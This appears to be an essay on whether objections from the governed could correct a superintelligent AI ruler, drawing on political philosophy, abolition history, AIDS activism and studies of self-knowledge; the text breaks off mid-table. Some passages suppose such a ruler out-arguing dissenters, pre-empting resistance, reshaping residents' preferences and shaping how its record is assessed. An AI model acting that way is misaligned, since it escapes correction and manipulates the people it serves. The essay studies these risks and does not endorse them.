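# Can human dissent correct a superintelligent ruler?

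## What would it take for human dissent to correct a superintelligent ruler?

A superintelligent ruler would be an AI that is far more capable than any human and that makes and enforces binding decisions on its own authority. Dissent is any objection that the people it governs express to what it does or plans, from a complaint to organised resistance. Among humans, dissent is one of the ordinary ways governments learn that they are wrong or are forced to stop. It is much less clear that dissent could correct a ruler that can out-argue its subjects, foresee what they will say and change what they want.

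This question has an older form in political theorists' debate over "guardianship", the claim that those who know best should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl rejected the claim, arguing that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue that ruling demands. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might well have the knowledge, so part of Dahl's argument might not apply to it. Rost argues more broadly that theories of legitimate government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly equal understanding, and that theorists left this assumption unstated because it had always held.

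No superintelligent ruler exists, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from philosophy, formal models, human institutions in which less informed people objected to better informed ones, and present AI systems. A formal model yields only what its assumptions imply, human elites had the same kind of mind as the people who objected to them, and present AI systems do not govern anyone. It is therefore easier to say how a correction could fail than how often it would.

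### Sovereigns and the case for deferring to them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, sorted possible advanced AIs by how they take instructions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range goals. A sovereign need not have political power. Katja Grace (2014), in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, says that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as one if it acted autonomously. A ruler is a sovereign that can also enforce its decisions.

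The genie's most important feature for dissent is that it stops after each command, which gives people a chance to object before the next one. A sovereign might describe its plans in advance, but nothing in its design makes it wait for an answer. The difference between the two is small, as Bostrom acknowledged. A genie given a broad enough command ("keep the people of this valley safe") would behave much like a sovereign.

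The reason anyone might want a superintelligent sovereign is what Bostrom called the principle of epistemic deference. As the reference entry *Principle of epistemic deference* states it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The principle also applies to questions beyond matters of fact, since people may not know what they really want or what is right, and a better mind could help them figure that out.

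Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, makes a strong case for acting on this idea in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written while he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He expects AIs to make decisions more virtuously, intelligently and quickly than people. He sees much less of a limit on how conscientious or compassionate an AI could be, because developers can build it with moral aims in view, whereas evolution shaped humans without regard to morality. Some coming decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space or how to contain technologies that let a small group threaten everyone, may be too hard for people, and some may have to be made faster than any human can decide. He adds that nearly every past society practised some systematic cruelty that its members found normal, so it would be suspicious if ours were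 an exception.

He also argues that handing over decisions would be less strange than it sounds. Citizens already hand power to representatives, and each generation leaves the future to successors whose values it does not share. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments doctors develop. And if digital minds come to vastly outnumber humans, a human electorate that ignores their welfare could do more harm than any loss of human votes would.

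Some people would rather keep humans in charge, with an AI as adviser. He replies that giving a rank amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's play. He also argues that people have already made most of the moral changes they do not mind making, so the errors left for an AI to correct will tend to be the ones people are most attached to. If that is right, we should expect loud protest when the ruler gets something important right, and protest alone would be poor evidence of a mistake.

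The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Carlsen and the amateur agree on what counts as winning, and the amateur can see nothing on the board that Carlsen cannot. A government and the people whose lives it changes may disagree about what counts as success, and the people may see things the government does not. Second, the comparison is about giving the amateur a veto. An amateur who could only speak would take up a little of Carlsen's time and might occasionally point out something he had missed, such as a stopped clock.

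Bentham's Bulldog attaches conditions to the handover as well. He wants strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims. It should also be good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences that can still change for good reasons, and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. He would hand most decisions to AIs only once they are immensely more intelligent than people. If the handover comes early, he would ideally make it reversible through a legal process comparable to a constitutional convention. In the follow-up essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives maybe 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, though he thinks AIs would probably come closer than humans even if they fell short.

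It is hard to see how people would verify some of these conditions. Forethought's interview with him discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how badly people judge philosophy above their own level. A reversible handover also depends on someone noticing that it has gone wrong and being able to object effectively. So even the case for deference depends largely on whether dissent still works.

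A separate objection is that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy." The objection may be right, but it doesn't settle whether dissent can correct a ruler, since a ruler might respond to objections or ignore them whether or not it has the right to rule.

### The valley town

Suppose a superintelligent ruler governs a valley town of 10,000 people. It has concluded that the valley is too dangerous to live in and plans to move the whole town to safer ground. It is 99% sure the residents will be better off, but some of them object.

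The ruler in this example means well. Rost assumes something similar about the AI authority he analyses, reasoning that questions of institutional design would be moot if the AI were pursuing ends of its own. He still finds structural failures under this assumption.

The ruler's 99% confidence could apply to the town as a whole or to each resident. If it applies to the town, there is a 1% chance that the move is a mistake. If it applies to each resident, a perfectly calibrated ruler should expect about 100 of the 10,000 to end up worse off, even if the move is good for the town. A resident who says "this is wrong" might mean that the move is bad for the town or that it is bad for her, and she may not have worked out which.

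### Information and leverage

Her objection could change the outcome by giving the ruler information it had not already taken into account, such as that the spring at the new site runs dry every August. It could also change the outcome if the governed had leverage, meaning the power to make the ruler worse off for ignoring them or to prevent it from doing so. For example, the residents could refuse to leave, the drivers could refuse to drive the lorries, or a court that the ruler cannot override could block the order.

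One act can do both, as when a crowd lying in the road holds up the lorries and also shows how much people mind. But opposition can easily stop a decision without changing the decision-maker's mind, as in a European Union case that Rost recounts. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, on the formal ground that the matter belonged with the member states. This obliged the European Commission to review the proposal, though not to drop it. The Commission did withdraw it, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support in the Council, where the member governments vote, and not because it accepted the parliaments' objection. If one takes the Commission at its word, the proposal was withdrawn for lack of votes, and the parliaments' argument changed nobody's mind.

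Dissent that only provides information can correct a ruler only if the ruler wants to get things right. Dissent backed by leverage can also work on an indifferent ruler, but it works just as well when the dissenters are mistaken. Three thousand residents who refuse to move can stop a rescue as well as a blunder. The example of an amateur with a veto over Carlsen's chess moves is a good reason to be wary of giving dissenters leverage, but not much of a reason to stop listening to them.

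Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives one reason to want dissent to do more than inform the ruler, even a benevolent one. For Pettit, a philosopher, people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) draws related distinctions. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. It can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team with the players' consent and for their good, but it plausibly becomes illegitimate when its holder could use it without responding to their interests. Bales separates this from people's power to build good lives for themselves, and from humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation, whose loss he calls disenfranchisement. The town could have excellent new houses and full schools but no influence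 over where it stands. Whether people would keep any leverage over a ruler that does not need their work is a further question. Without leverage, their dissent can inform the ruler only as long as it chooses to listen.

### What the ruler might have wrong

The ruler could have its facts wrong, for example about how fast the hillside is moving. Its advantage over the residents is greatest on factual questions, and most objections about geology from non-geologists will add nothing. Still, a resident may have seen a crack that no instrument recorded, and the ruler can check this kind of objection by inspecting the site.

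The ruler could also be wrong about what is good for particular people. Suppose an elderly man manages alone only because the woman next door notices when his curtains stay shut. The plan gives both of them better houses, two kilometres apart. Neither averages for the town nor a survey of the hillside will show that he depends on her. He may know relevant facts that the ruler doesn't, so objections like his seem the most likely source of information the ruler lacks. They are also hard to check, because so much of the evidence is his own word.

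Dissent may not correct errors in the ruler's basic values, even if the ruler understands it. A ruler that values safety, health and comfort but gives no weight to whether people govern themselves could understand every objection about self-government, predict to the day how long the residents' resentment would last, and carry on, because by its own standards nothing is wrong. Grace describes a similar difficulty with an AI that previews its plans for people's approval. A short preview can't cover everything about the future, so the AI has to choose which details to show them. If it is wrong about their values and does not know how it is wrong, it has no reason to pick the details that would have alarmed them. The preview helps only when the AI suspects that some feature might bother people but is unsure.

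Whether an objection can inform a ruler about values depends on what the ruler is trying to do. Bentham's Bulldog would have AIs pursue whatever is objectively good, if anything is, and otherwise a compromise among the moral views people would hold after ideal reflection, with each view weighted like a party in a parliament. If the ruler pursues the compromise, residents' objections are evidence of what they value. That evidence may be weak, because the compromise counts the views they would reach on reflection, and the ruler may judge that they would drop the view behind the objection. If the ruler pursues the objective good, it is not obvious that their objections are evidence about what is good. A ruler that is unsure of its own values has some reason to listen in either case. If it is sure of its values and wrong, residents can correct it only if they have leverage over it.

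The residents can be the ones with the wrong values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people almost completely neglect the suffering of wild animals. If the move were partly meant to end great suffering among the valley's wild animals, the town might object unanimously and still be wrong.

### From an error to a correction

For dissent to correct a superintelligent ruler, someone must first notice that the ruler has made an error and say so. The ruler must then give her objection the weight it deserves, which depends on how much more likely she is to object if the ruler is wrong than if it is right. Finally, the ruler must revise its plan, or people must make it stop.

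The residents will find it hard to notice a mistake because they will never see the life they would have had in the valley. Someone who does notice may keep quiet because she is tired or afraid, or because she assumes the ruler already knows. The ruler can also revise its decision too late, after the old houses are gone. Speed is an advantage of a superintelligent ruler, but it also leaves people less time to catch its mistakes.

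Small chances of failure add up along such a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing an error, speaking up, being heard and getting a result each have an 80% chance once the previous step has succeeded. Dissent would then correct about 41% of errors. More objectors improve the odds, unless the same obstacle stops all of them.

Rost gives a reason to fear that. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governors and politicians can replace them, so one check makes up for another. All of these checks, though, rely on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that the checks weaken together when the authority far surpasses its overseers in every relevant respect.

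The ruler's most visible power over the chain would be its ability to out-argue people. A resident raises a worry at the meeting, then withdraws it because she cannot answer the ruler's reply. That is how argument should work if the worry was mistaken, but if it was sound and she could not defend it, the ruler's error goes uncorrected and her neighbours may conclude that the worry was baseless.

If a superintelligent ruler has already foreseen a dissenter's objection and weighed it properly, it learns nothing when she makes it, and nothing has gone wrong. But a ruler that can foresee objections can also foresee resistance. It knows which lorry drivers will refuse to drive, and can arrange replacements well in advance.

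The power to reshape people can also keep them from noticing an error in the first place. Bales, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, notes that one can exercise power over people by influencing their beliefs and preferences to suit one's own interests. Residents who have come to want the move will not notice an error in it. Rost observes that a sufficiently capable ruler could also anticipate and shape the measures others would use to assess its record. If a survey found the residents content a year after the move, the decision might have been good, or the ruler might have since talked them into liking a bad one.

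## Have weaker dissenters corrected better-informed elites before?

People with little power or schooling have helped to correct elites who had plenty of both. The case philosophers discuss most is the abolition of slavery. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that moral argument did little to move slavery's defenders, and that disruptive collective action that included the oppressed did much more. If she is right, dissent can correct elites in ways their own reflection cannot, though it is less clear that this would hold for a ruler that isn't human.

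### Anderson's argument from abolition

In Anderson's explanation, people with the power to enforce what they want without answering to anyone find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. They distort the facts or the principle, often without noticing, until the obligation no longer seems to apply.

Anderson's best example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who believed in universal human rights and saw that slavery violated them, yet wanted emancipation to take decades. As the philosopher Agnes Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, though cruel, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. But he thought women should get equal rights immediately. Anderson takes this difference as a sign that he was biased. He had the right principle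 but imagined facts that excused him from applying it to slavery immediately.

Argument rarely overcame this kind of bias. Slavery's defenders could accept the Golden Rule and still deny that it condemned slavery. The historian Alec Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, thinks they even had the better arguments in the American debate about the Bible, which often regulates slavery and never condemns it as such. One exception was the South Carolina slaveholder W. H. Brisbane, whom Anderson (2014) discusses in *The Quest for Free Labor*. Brisbane could not refute an antislavery argument without giving up his republican principles, and he eventually freed the people he had enslaved. Few slaveholders followed him.

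What people did could settle a dispute that argument had not. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were better off than wage workers in the North. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson answers that a steady stream of people escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. That pattern would be very strange if the slaveholders' claim were true, and nobody had to win a debate to produce it.

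Escape was one form of what Anderson calls contention: complaining about the rules, demanding that they change, and acting in ways that stop them from working normally. Enslaved people also broke tools and left plantations without a pass. Anderson thinks contention has to disrupt the lives of the powerful as well as inform them, because people who can act with impunity can avoid hearing criticism. According to Tam, unrest in the French Caribbean and the American South led the authorities to grant enslaved people Saturday afternoons off and a right to complain formally about abuse.

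Anderson also thinks the oppressed must take part themselves, because sympathetic outsiders tend to misunderstand what they want. White abolitionists often treated slavery as a matter of cruelty, which called for pity and protection, while Black abolitionists demanded legal and political rights. After emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people contested the terms of their work. Anderson argues that they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

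### From Benjamin Lay to emancipation

The early abolitionists had very little leverage. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, a former sailor just over four feet tall, told a large Quaker meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, that slave keeping was the greatest sin in the world. He then ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a hidden bladder of red juice, which spattered the slaveholders.

In Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, the historian Marcus Rediker describes what followed. Several Quakers carried Lay out of the building, their leaders condemned his book, and his own meeting expelled him. At least three of the four most prominent Quaker leaders in Philadelphia owned slaves. Lay had less standing, but he had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping. He was also easy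 to dismiss. Ryrie admires his moral clarity but can see why his neighbours might have laughed at him.

Twenty years later the Philadelphia Quakers began to discipline members who traded slaves, though they allowed slaveholding itself for another 18 years. Lay lived just long enough to hear the news. It is hard to say how much of the change was his doing. Rediker mentions "much agitation from below", but also a wider campaign of religious reform by Quakers who hoped to appease an angry God.

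By the 1780s British abolitionists could draw on Africans' own accounts. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, published books against slavery. Philip Quaque, an African Anglican priest stationed on the coast of modern Ghana, wrote about the trade he saw there and became an important informant for the campaign. After twenty years of petitions, sugar boycotts and parliamentary manoeuvring, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery legal in the colonies.

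In 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, led a mostly peaceful general strike of some 60,000 enslaved people. The reprisals were vicious, and the authorities hanged Sharpe. Ryrie thinks the rising helped to bring about the abolition act of 1833, which compensated slaveholders and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. He adds that it was the violence against white missionaries that outraged the British public, so the strikers' suffering may have counted for less than the missionaries'.

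American abolitionists won over some individuals. The campaigner William Lloyd Garrison said he had never hated slavery so intensely as when he heard a speech by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from it. But nobody persuaded most of the South's slaveholders, and slavery ended there only after a war that killed over 600,000 people. American slaveholders are a poor example of a corrected elite if correcting an elite means changing its mind. Dissent helped to end slavery, mostly by moving other people to act against the slaveholders.

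### Was it the resistance?

Resistance by enslaved people cannot fully explain abolition, because it began long before. The 80,000 Hours podcast notes, in its introduction to an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, that enslaved people attacked slavery in many earlier societies. No lasting movement against it appeared until the British one. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes that movement's timing mainly to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Resistance could also backfire in the short run. The uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed the people who took part in it, but according to Ryrie, stories of its atrocities made British abolitionists look dangerously naive.

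Tam doubts that Anderson's account fits the British case at all. Most of the people who signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the campaign. Tam also argues that the public needed no moral lesson, because it already knew that slavery was wrong and tolerated the trade for the sake of national prosperity and glory. On her reading, Britons persuaded one another by appealing to national honour, arguing that a country so proud of its freedom should not trade in human beings. She accepts that rebellions and black writers mattered, but thinks they worked alongside a movement that white Britons ran.

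If Tam is right, enslaved people's objections succeeded partly because some members of the powerful group took them up and had the standing to shame the rest. A superintelligent ruler might have no peers whose opinion it cared about. The residents of the valley town might then have no one to do for them what British abolitionists did for enslaved people, unless other AIs took on that role.

Some groups have gained protection without resisting. In 1822 Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, and in 1833 it limited children's working hours in textile mills. Cattle couldn't campaign for the first law, and adults did most of the campaigning for the second. Denmark became the first state to outlaw the transatlantic slave trade in 1792, largely on the initiative of its finance minister, who owned slaves himself. So mass resistance by the victims can't be a general requirement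 for moral progress, or animals and future generations could never benefit from it.

Anderson's best reply is probably that protection granted from above tends to stop where it would inconvenience the protectors. The Danish law let the slave trade continue for ten more years, which slaveholders used to import record numbers of people. The cattle law prohibited beating cows but still allowed people to eat them. A benevolent ruler might not be protecting its own convenience, but it could still leave out things that people would have demanded for themselves, such as a say in where their town stands.

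Other theories of moral progress give dissent a smaller role. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that humans evolved to narrow their moral concern when they sense threats such as disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders, but can widen it when institutions make life safer and more prosperous. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), argues that certain social mechanisms push societies fairly consistently towards moral improvement once suitable institutions are in place. On either view, a protest that fails in one century might succeed in another because conditions have changed, even if the protesters are no braver and their arguments are no better.

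Both theories have trouble explaining parts of this history. The Netherlands was rich and fairly secure by the standards of the time, yet it had little abolitionist activity and kept slavery until 1863. 80,000 Hours also reports an argument that abolition was not inevitable. If it had been, several societies should have independently produced lasting movements against slavery, but only one did. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the British movement spread so widely that later movements could hardly have been independent of it.

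Buchanan and Powell's theory is specifically about how humans respond to threats, so it has limited application to a superintelligent ruler. Sauer's theory puts more weight on the institutions around the ruler. On this view, dissent would matter to the extent that those institutions used it.

### AIDS activists and clinical trials

Slaveholders were better educated than the people they enslaved, but not better informed about what slavery was like. AIDS activists in the United States, by contrast, challenged people who knew more than they did about the subject in dispute. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells their story in *Impure Science* (1996).

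In the late 1980s many people with AIDS could get experimental drugs only by joining a clinical trial, in which they might receive a placebo. Researchers wanted similar patients who followed instructions and took no other medicines, so that any difference in outcomes would be due to the drug. Activists, many from the protest group ACT UP, pointed out that people who expected to die soon would not follow these rules. Some participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, and others shared pills or secretly took other treatments, so the trials were less controlled than they appeared. Activists wanted trials to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines, and some biostatisticians wanted the same for their own reasons.

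The activists had leverage because trials need volunteers. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Several activists also learned enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers on the researchers' own terms, and by the early 1990s activists sat on committees that planned government-funded trials. Researchers loosened some of their rules, partly under pressure and partly because they came to agree. Compared with abolition, this is a clearer case of a better-informed elite learning from people who knew less overall.

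The activists also got important things wrong. They demanded quick access to drugs that turned out not to work, such as dextran sulfate, which the body barely absorbs when swallowed. They pressed the FDA to approve drugs based on laboratory measurements, especially counts of CD4 immune cells, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 the European Concorde trial reported that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms raised their CD4 counts but did not improve their survival.

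Some activists then had second thoughts. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a large trial before it approved the new drug saquinavir, and other activists were furious. The activists had learned a good deal as patients about how patients would behave in a trial, but they could not learn from that experience whether a higher CD4 count meant a longer life.

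### Dissenters who were wrong

People remember Lay and ACT UP partly because they were right about so much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an elite hears 1,000 serious objections, of which 50 are sound. If people later remember 40 of the sound objections and 20 of the others, two thirds of the remembered objections will be sound, although only one in twenty of all the objections was. One good case is still enough to show that weaker dissenters have corrected an elite, but this selective memory affects how much weight a ruler should give the next objector merely because she resembles the famous ones.

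Calling abolition a correction may also beg the question, because people today judge it from within a world that abolition helped to make. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms after reducing their biases or trying out different ways of living, we have reason to think the change is progress. This test would be useful under a ruler that can change what people want, because it does not depend on their later approval.

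Marginal dissent about AIDS also did enormous harm. From 1987 Peter Duesberg, a biologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless and that AIDS had other causes, including the AIDS drug AZT. Nearly all AIDS researchers rejected this, but a San Francisco group using the ACT UP name eventually took his side. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such views seriously. He put Duesberg and other dissenters on an official panel in 2000, and his government held back antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

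Other dissenters helped to limit the damage. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African movement that included many people with HIV, took the government to court. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine, a drug that makes mothers less likely to pass HIV to their babies, available in public hospitals. Duesberg and the campaign both defied powerful institutions with great conviction, so someone who knew only that could not have told which of them to believe. Duesberg's theory did most of its harm once a head of state was willing to act on it.

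### What carries over to a superintelligent ruler

In all these cases the dissenters matched the elite in natural ability. AIDS activists could learn to argue with virologists in a few years, and Ryrie calls Douglass the century's most searing and subtle critic of slavery. The residents of the valley could not catch up with a superintelligence by studying. They might still report things it had not seen. But the AIDS activists also argued about what the facts meant for the design of a clinical trial, and the residents would find that part of their work hardest to repeat.

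The elites' errors also tended to serve their interests, slaveholders' most of all. A superintelligence might have no such interests to protect. In Anderson's account, disruption matters largely because it breaks through self-serving bias, so people would have less reason to disrupt the plans of a ruler without that bias and more reason to simply tell it things. But some of the errors she blames on power may come from isolation. Condorcet could imagine vengeful mobs partly because he lived so far from the people he was imagining, and a ruler with no selfish aims could have a similarly poor idea of how the people it governs live.

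A ruler can also be wrong without gaining anything by it. Suppose developers in 1850 had trained an AI on everything then in print in the American South. It would have read many books claiming that enslaved people were content, and might have picked up the slaveholders' bias without sharing their interests. Reports of people escaping north would have been good evidence against what it had learned. The valley's ruler could have a similar gap, and residents' objections might be the first sign of it. For example, its training data might contain a great deal about housing but very little about neighbours who notice when a curtain stays shut.

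This would help only if the training had not also taught the ruler to misread objections. Tam recounts that after emancipation, freed people in the former slave societies refused long hours, rested from injuries and grew food for their families. White observers saw this as laziness and took it as proof that the freed people were unfit for freedom. An AI that had learned from those observers could record every act of resistance accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. The Jamaican planters were left with uncut cane when people stopped work, whatever they thought the strike meant, but a ruler that did not need human labour might lose nothing.

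## What do people know about themselves that the ruler might not?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill claimed that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This was one of his reasons for thinking that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. He argued that outsiders who interfere rely on general assumptions about people, and that even when those assumptions are true, they are likely to misapply them to a particular person.

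Mill was thinking of neighbours, magistrates and moral reformers. A superintelligent ruler might know far more about each person than any of them did. In the valley town, it might have noticed years ago that a neighbour checks every morning that the elderly man's curtains are open. Whether the ruler can learn anything from his objection to the move then depends on what he still knows better than it does.

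### Evidence, accuracy and authority

Philosophers use "privileged access" for the special way a person knows her own experiences and values. The phrase can cover three claims. The weakest is that people have evidence about themselves that others lack, as when a resident lies awake dreading the move and tells nobody. A stronger claim is that people's reports about themselves are usually accurate. The third claim, about authority, is that what a person says partly settles what her values are. On this view, when a woman decides that living near her sister matters more to her than living somewhere safe, she both reports a fact about herself and helps make it true.

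One of these claims can be true when another is false. The driver in a car crash has evidence that nobody else has, but may still give a confused account of the crash. A novelist decides how her book ends even if she can't explain her choice. Mill's claim, read closely, is only about evidence. He credited ordinary people with better "means of knowledge", which a person can have and still use badly.

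A ruler that accepted only the claim about evidence would have reason to collect objections, but it would have reason to take them at face value only if it also thought that people describe themselves accurately. If it accepted the claim about authority, it would have some reason to heed even objections from which it learned nothing.

### Mistakes about oneself

Psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When an interviewer asked for their reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it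 could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation guess at a plausible cause, just as a stranger would.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence weakens the claim about accuracy mainly where people explain their own reactions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* quotes the psychologist George Mandler, who wrote that people often have access only to the products of their mental processes. A resident may not know how she came to dislike the plan but still know that she dislikes it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this, and thought that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. If the resident says that she opposes the move because the new windows are too small, the ruler might enlarge the windows and find that she still opposes it. Her opposition would still be a sign that something is wrong, but it would not reliably show what.

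Choosing between identical stockings is also trivial. Someone who refuses to leave the house where she raised her children may understand her reasons better than the shoppers understood theirs. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that people can report quite well on what they are attending to at the time.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people are often wrong even about their current experience. In his example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He looks inward and sincerely finds no anger, but he is wrong, and she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He allows that it is hard to be badly mistaken about a severe pain. But much of what residents would tell the ruler (that they feel settled, that they would be lonely,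 that they don't mind) is more like the anger than the pain. A ruler that could read every face in town might often know residents' feelings better than they do.

If Schwitzgebel is right, people's reports are inaccurate in some of the areas where Nisbett and Wilson still trusted them. Neither criticism shows that people lack private evidence. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is useful to anyone who knows about the error. A ruler could likewise correct for the ways people misreport themselves if it had something to check their reports against. Both criticisms also leave much of the claim about authority intact. Schwitzgebel can't stop being angry by denying it, but he partly decides what he wants from his marriage.

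### What patients' reports add

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what experts miss when they rely on their own measurements. *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy* summarises earlier studies in which clinicians recorded fewer and milder symptoms than patients reported. That alone doesn't show who is right, since patients might exaggerate.

Knee pain is a better test. In the United States, Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. A doctor who trusted those grades would conclude that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, perhaps from stress. In 2021, researchers trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than what grade a radiologist gave. They used about 25,000 X-rays for training and development, and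 tested the network on another 11,320 from 1,295 other patients.

In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on a 100-point pain scale. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this gap, and the network's readings of the same X-rays accounted for 43%. So some of the unexplained pain had visible signs in the knee that were missed by the standard grading system, which doctors had developed decades earlier in white British populations.

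It took thousands of patients' reports to show that the radiologists' grades left something out. No single report could have shown this, because pain scores vary for many reasons, and the network's readings explained only 16% of the variation in them, against 10% for the grades. It also mattered whose reports were included. The network accounted for nearly five times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, but only 2.3 times as much when the researchers retrained it without any Black patients. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using, and they tested it only on patients from one project.

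Once trained, the network could estimate a new patient's pain from her X-ray alone, but it left so much variation unexplained that it would be a poor substitute for asking her how much her knee hurt. A ruler that hoped to learn from enough of people's objections that it no longer needed to hear them might face the same problem.

Reports can also help the people who make them. *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017) reports on 766 patients who were starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer at one New York hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to report 12 common symptoms through a website, at appointments and between them. A severe or worsening symptom triggered an email to a nurse, and nurses took some clinical action in response to 77% of these alerts. The patients who reported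 symptoms lived for a median of 31.2 months, against 26.0 months for patients who received usual care. After adjustment for differences such as age and type of cancer, their risk of death at any given time was about 17% lower, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 30% lower. The researchers had not planned the survival analysis when they designed the trial.

The larger PRO-TECT trial did not repeat the survival gain. It randomised 52 community cancer practices in 26 states, with 1,191 patients, and made survival its primary outcome. According to UNC Lineberger's *electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life*, a news release from the cancer centre whose researchers led the trial, patients who reported their symptoms lived about as long as those who did not. But their physical function took longer to deteriorate, a median of 12.6 months against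 8.5, and they made about 6% fewer emergency visits.

Before the PRO-TECT results came out, *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening on the Survival of People*, a meta-analysis, found too little evidence to conclude that symptom reporting extends life. *Barriers encountered and implementation strategies deployed to facilitate real-world remote symptom monitoring* cites French studies in which lung cancer patients who reported symptoms lived 7.6 months longer, so the effect may depend on the disease and on what doctors can do once they know about the symptoms. The reports probably helped clinicians keep patients well for longer, but it is much less certain that they helped patients live longer.

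Patients with usual care in the New York trial discussed their symptoms at appointments and could telephone the office between visits. Patients who were regularly asked about their symptoms through the system still had a better quality of life, which suggests that a ruler could learn more by asking people how they are than by waiting for them to object.

### Predicting people instead of asking them

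Cancer doctors need patients' reports partly because they see each patient only now and then. A ruler might observe people all the time and predict what they would say. Researchers have begun to test how well language models can predict the responses of particular people, in simulations often called "digital twins".

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. In their well-known original result, the simulations matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*,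 point out that outsiders could not check this figure because the data are not public.

The simulations did capture real information about individuals, but less than the 85% suggests. In a 2026 revision of the study, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample would have been right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of the rate at which people matched themselves. Simulations given only a person's demographics were right 60.4% of the time. Simulations given both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions reached 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from the most common answer to the person's own consistency.

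Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games with money at stake, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to someone else. Simulations that drew on the interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than simulations that drew on demographics, or than a guess that everyone would make the average choice. People may describe their values sincerely without being able to say how they will act on them, which fits what Nisbett and Wilson found about how people explain their own behavior.

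Digital twins have done worse on unfamiliar questions. Peng and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then put 19 new studies with 164 outcomes to both the people and their twins. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's on the response scale, with 1 as a perfect match:

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
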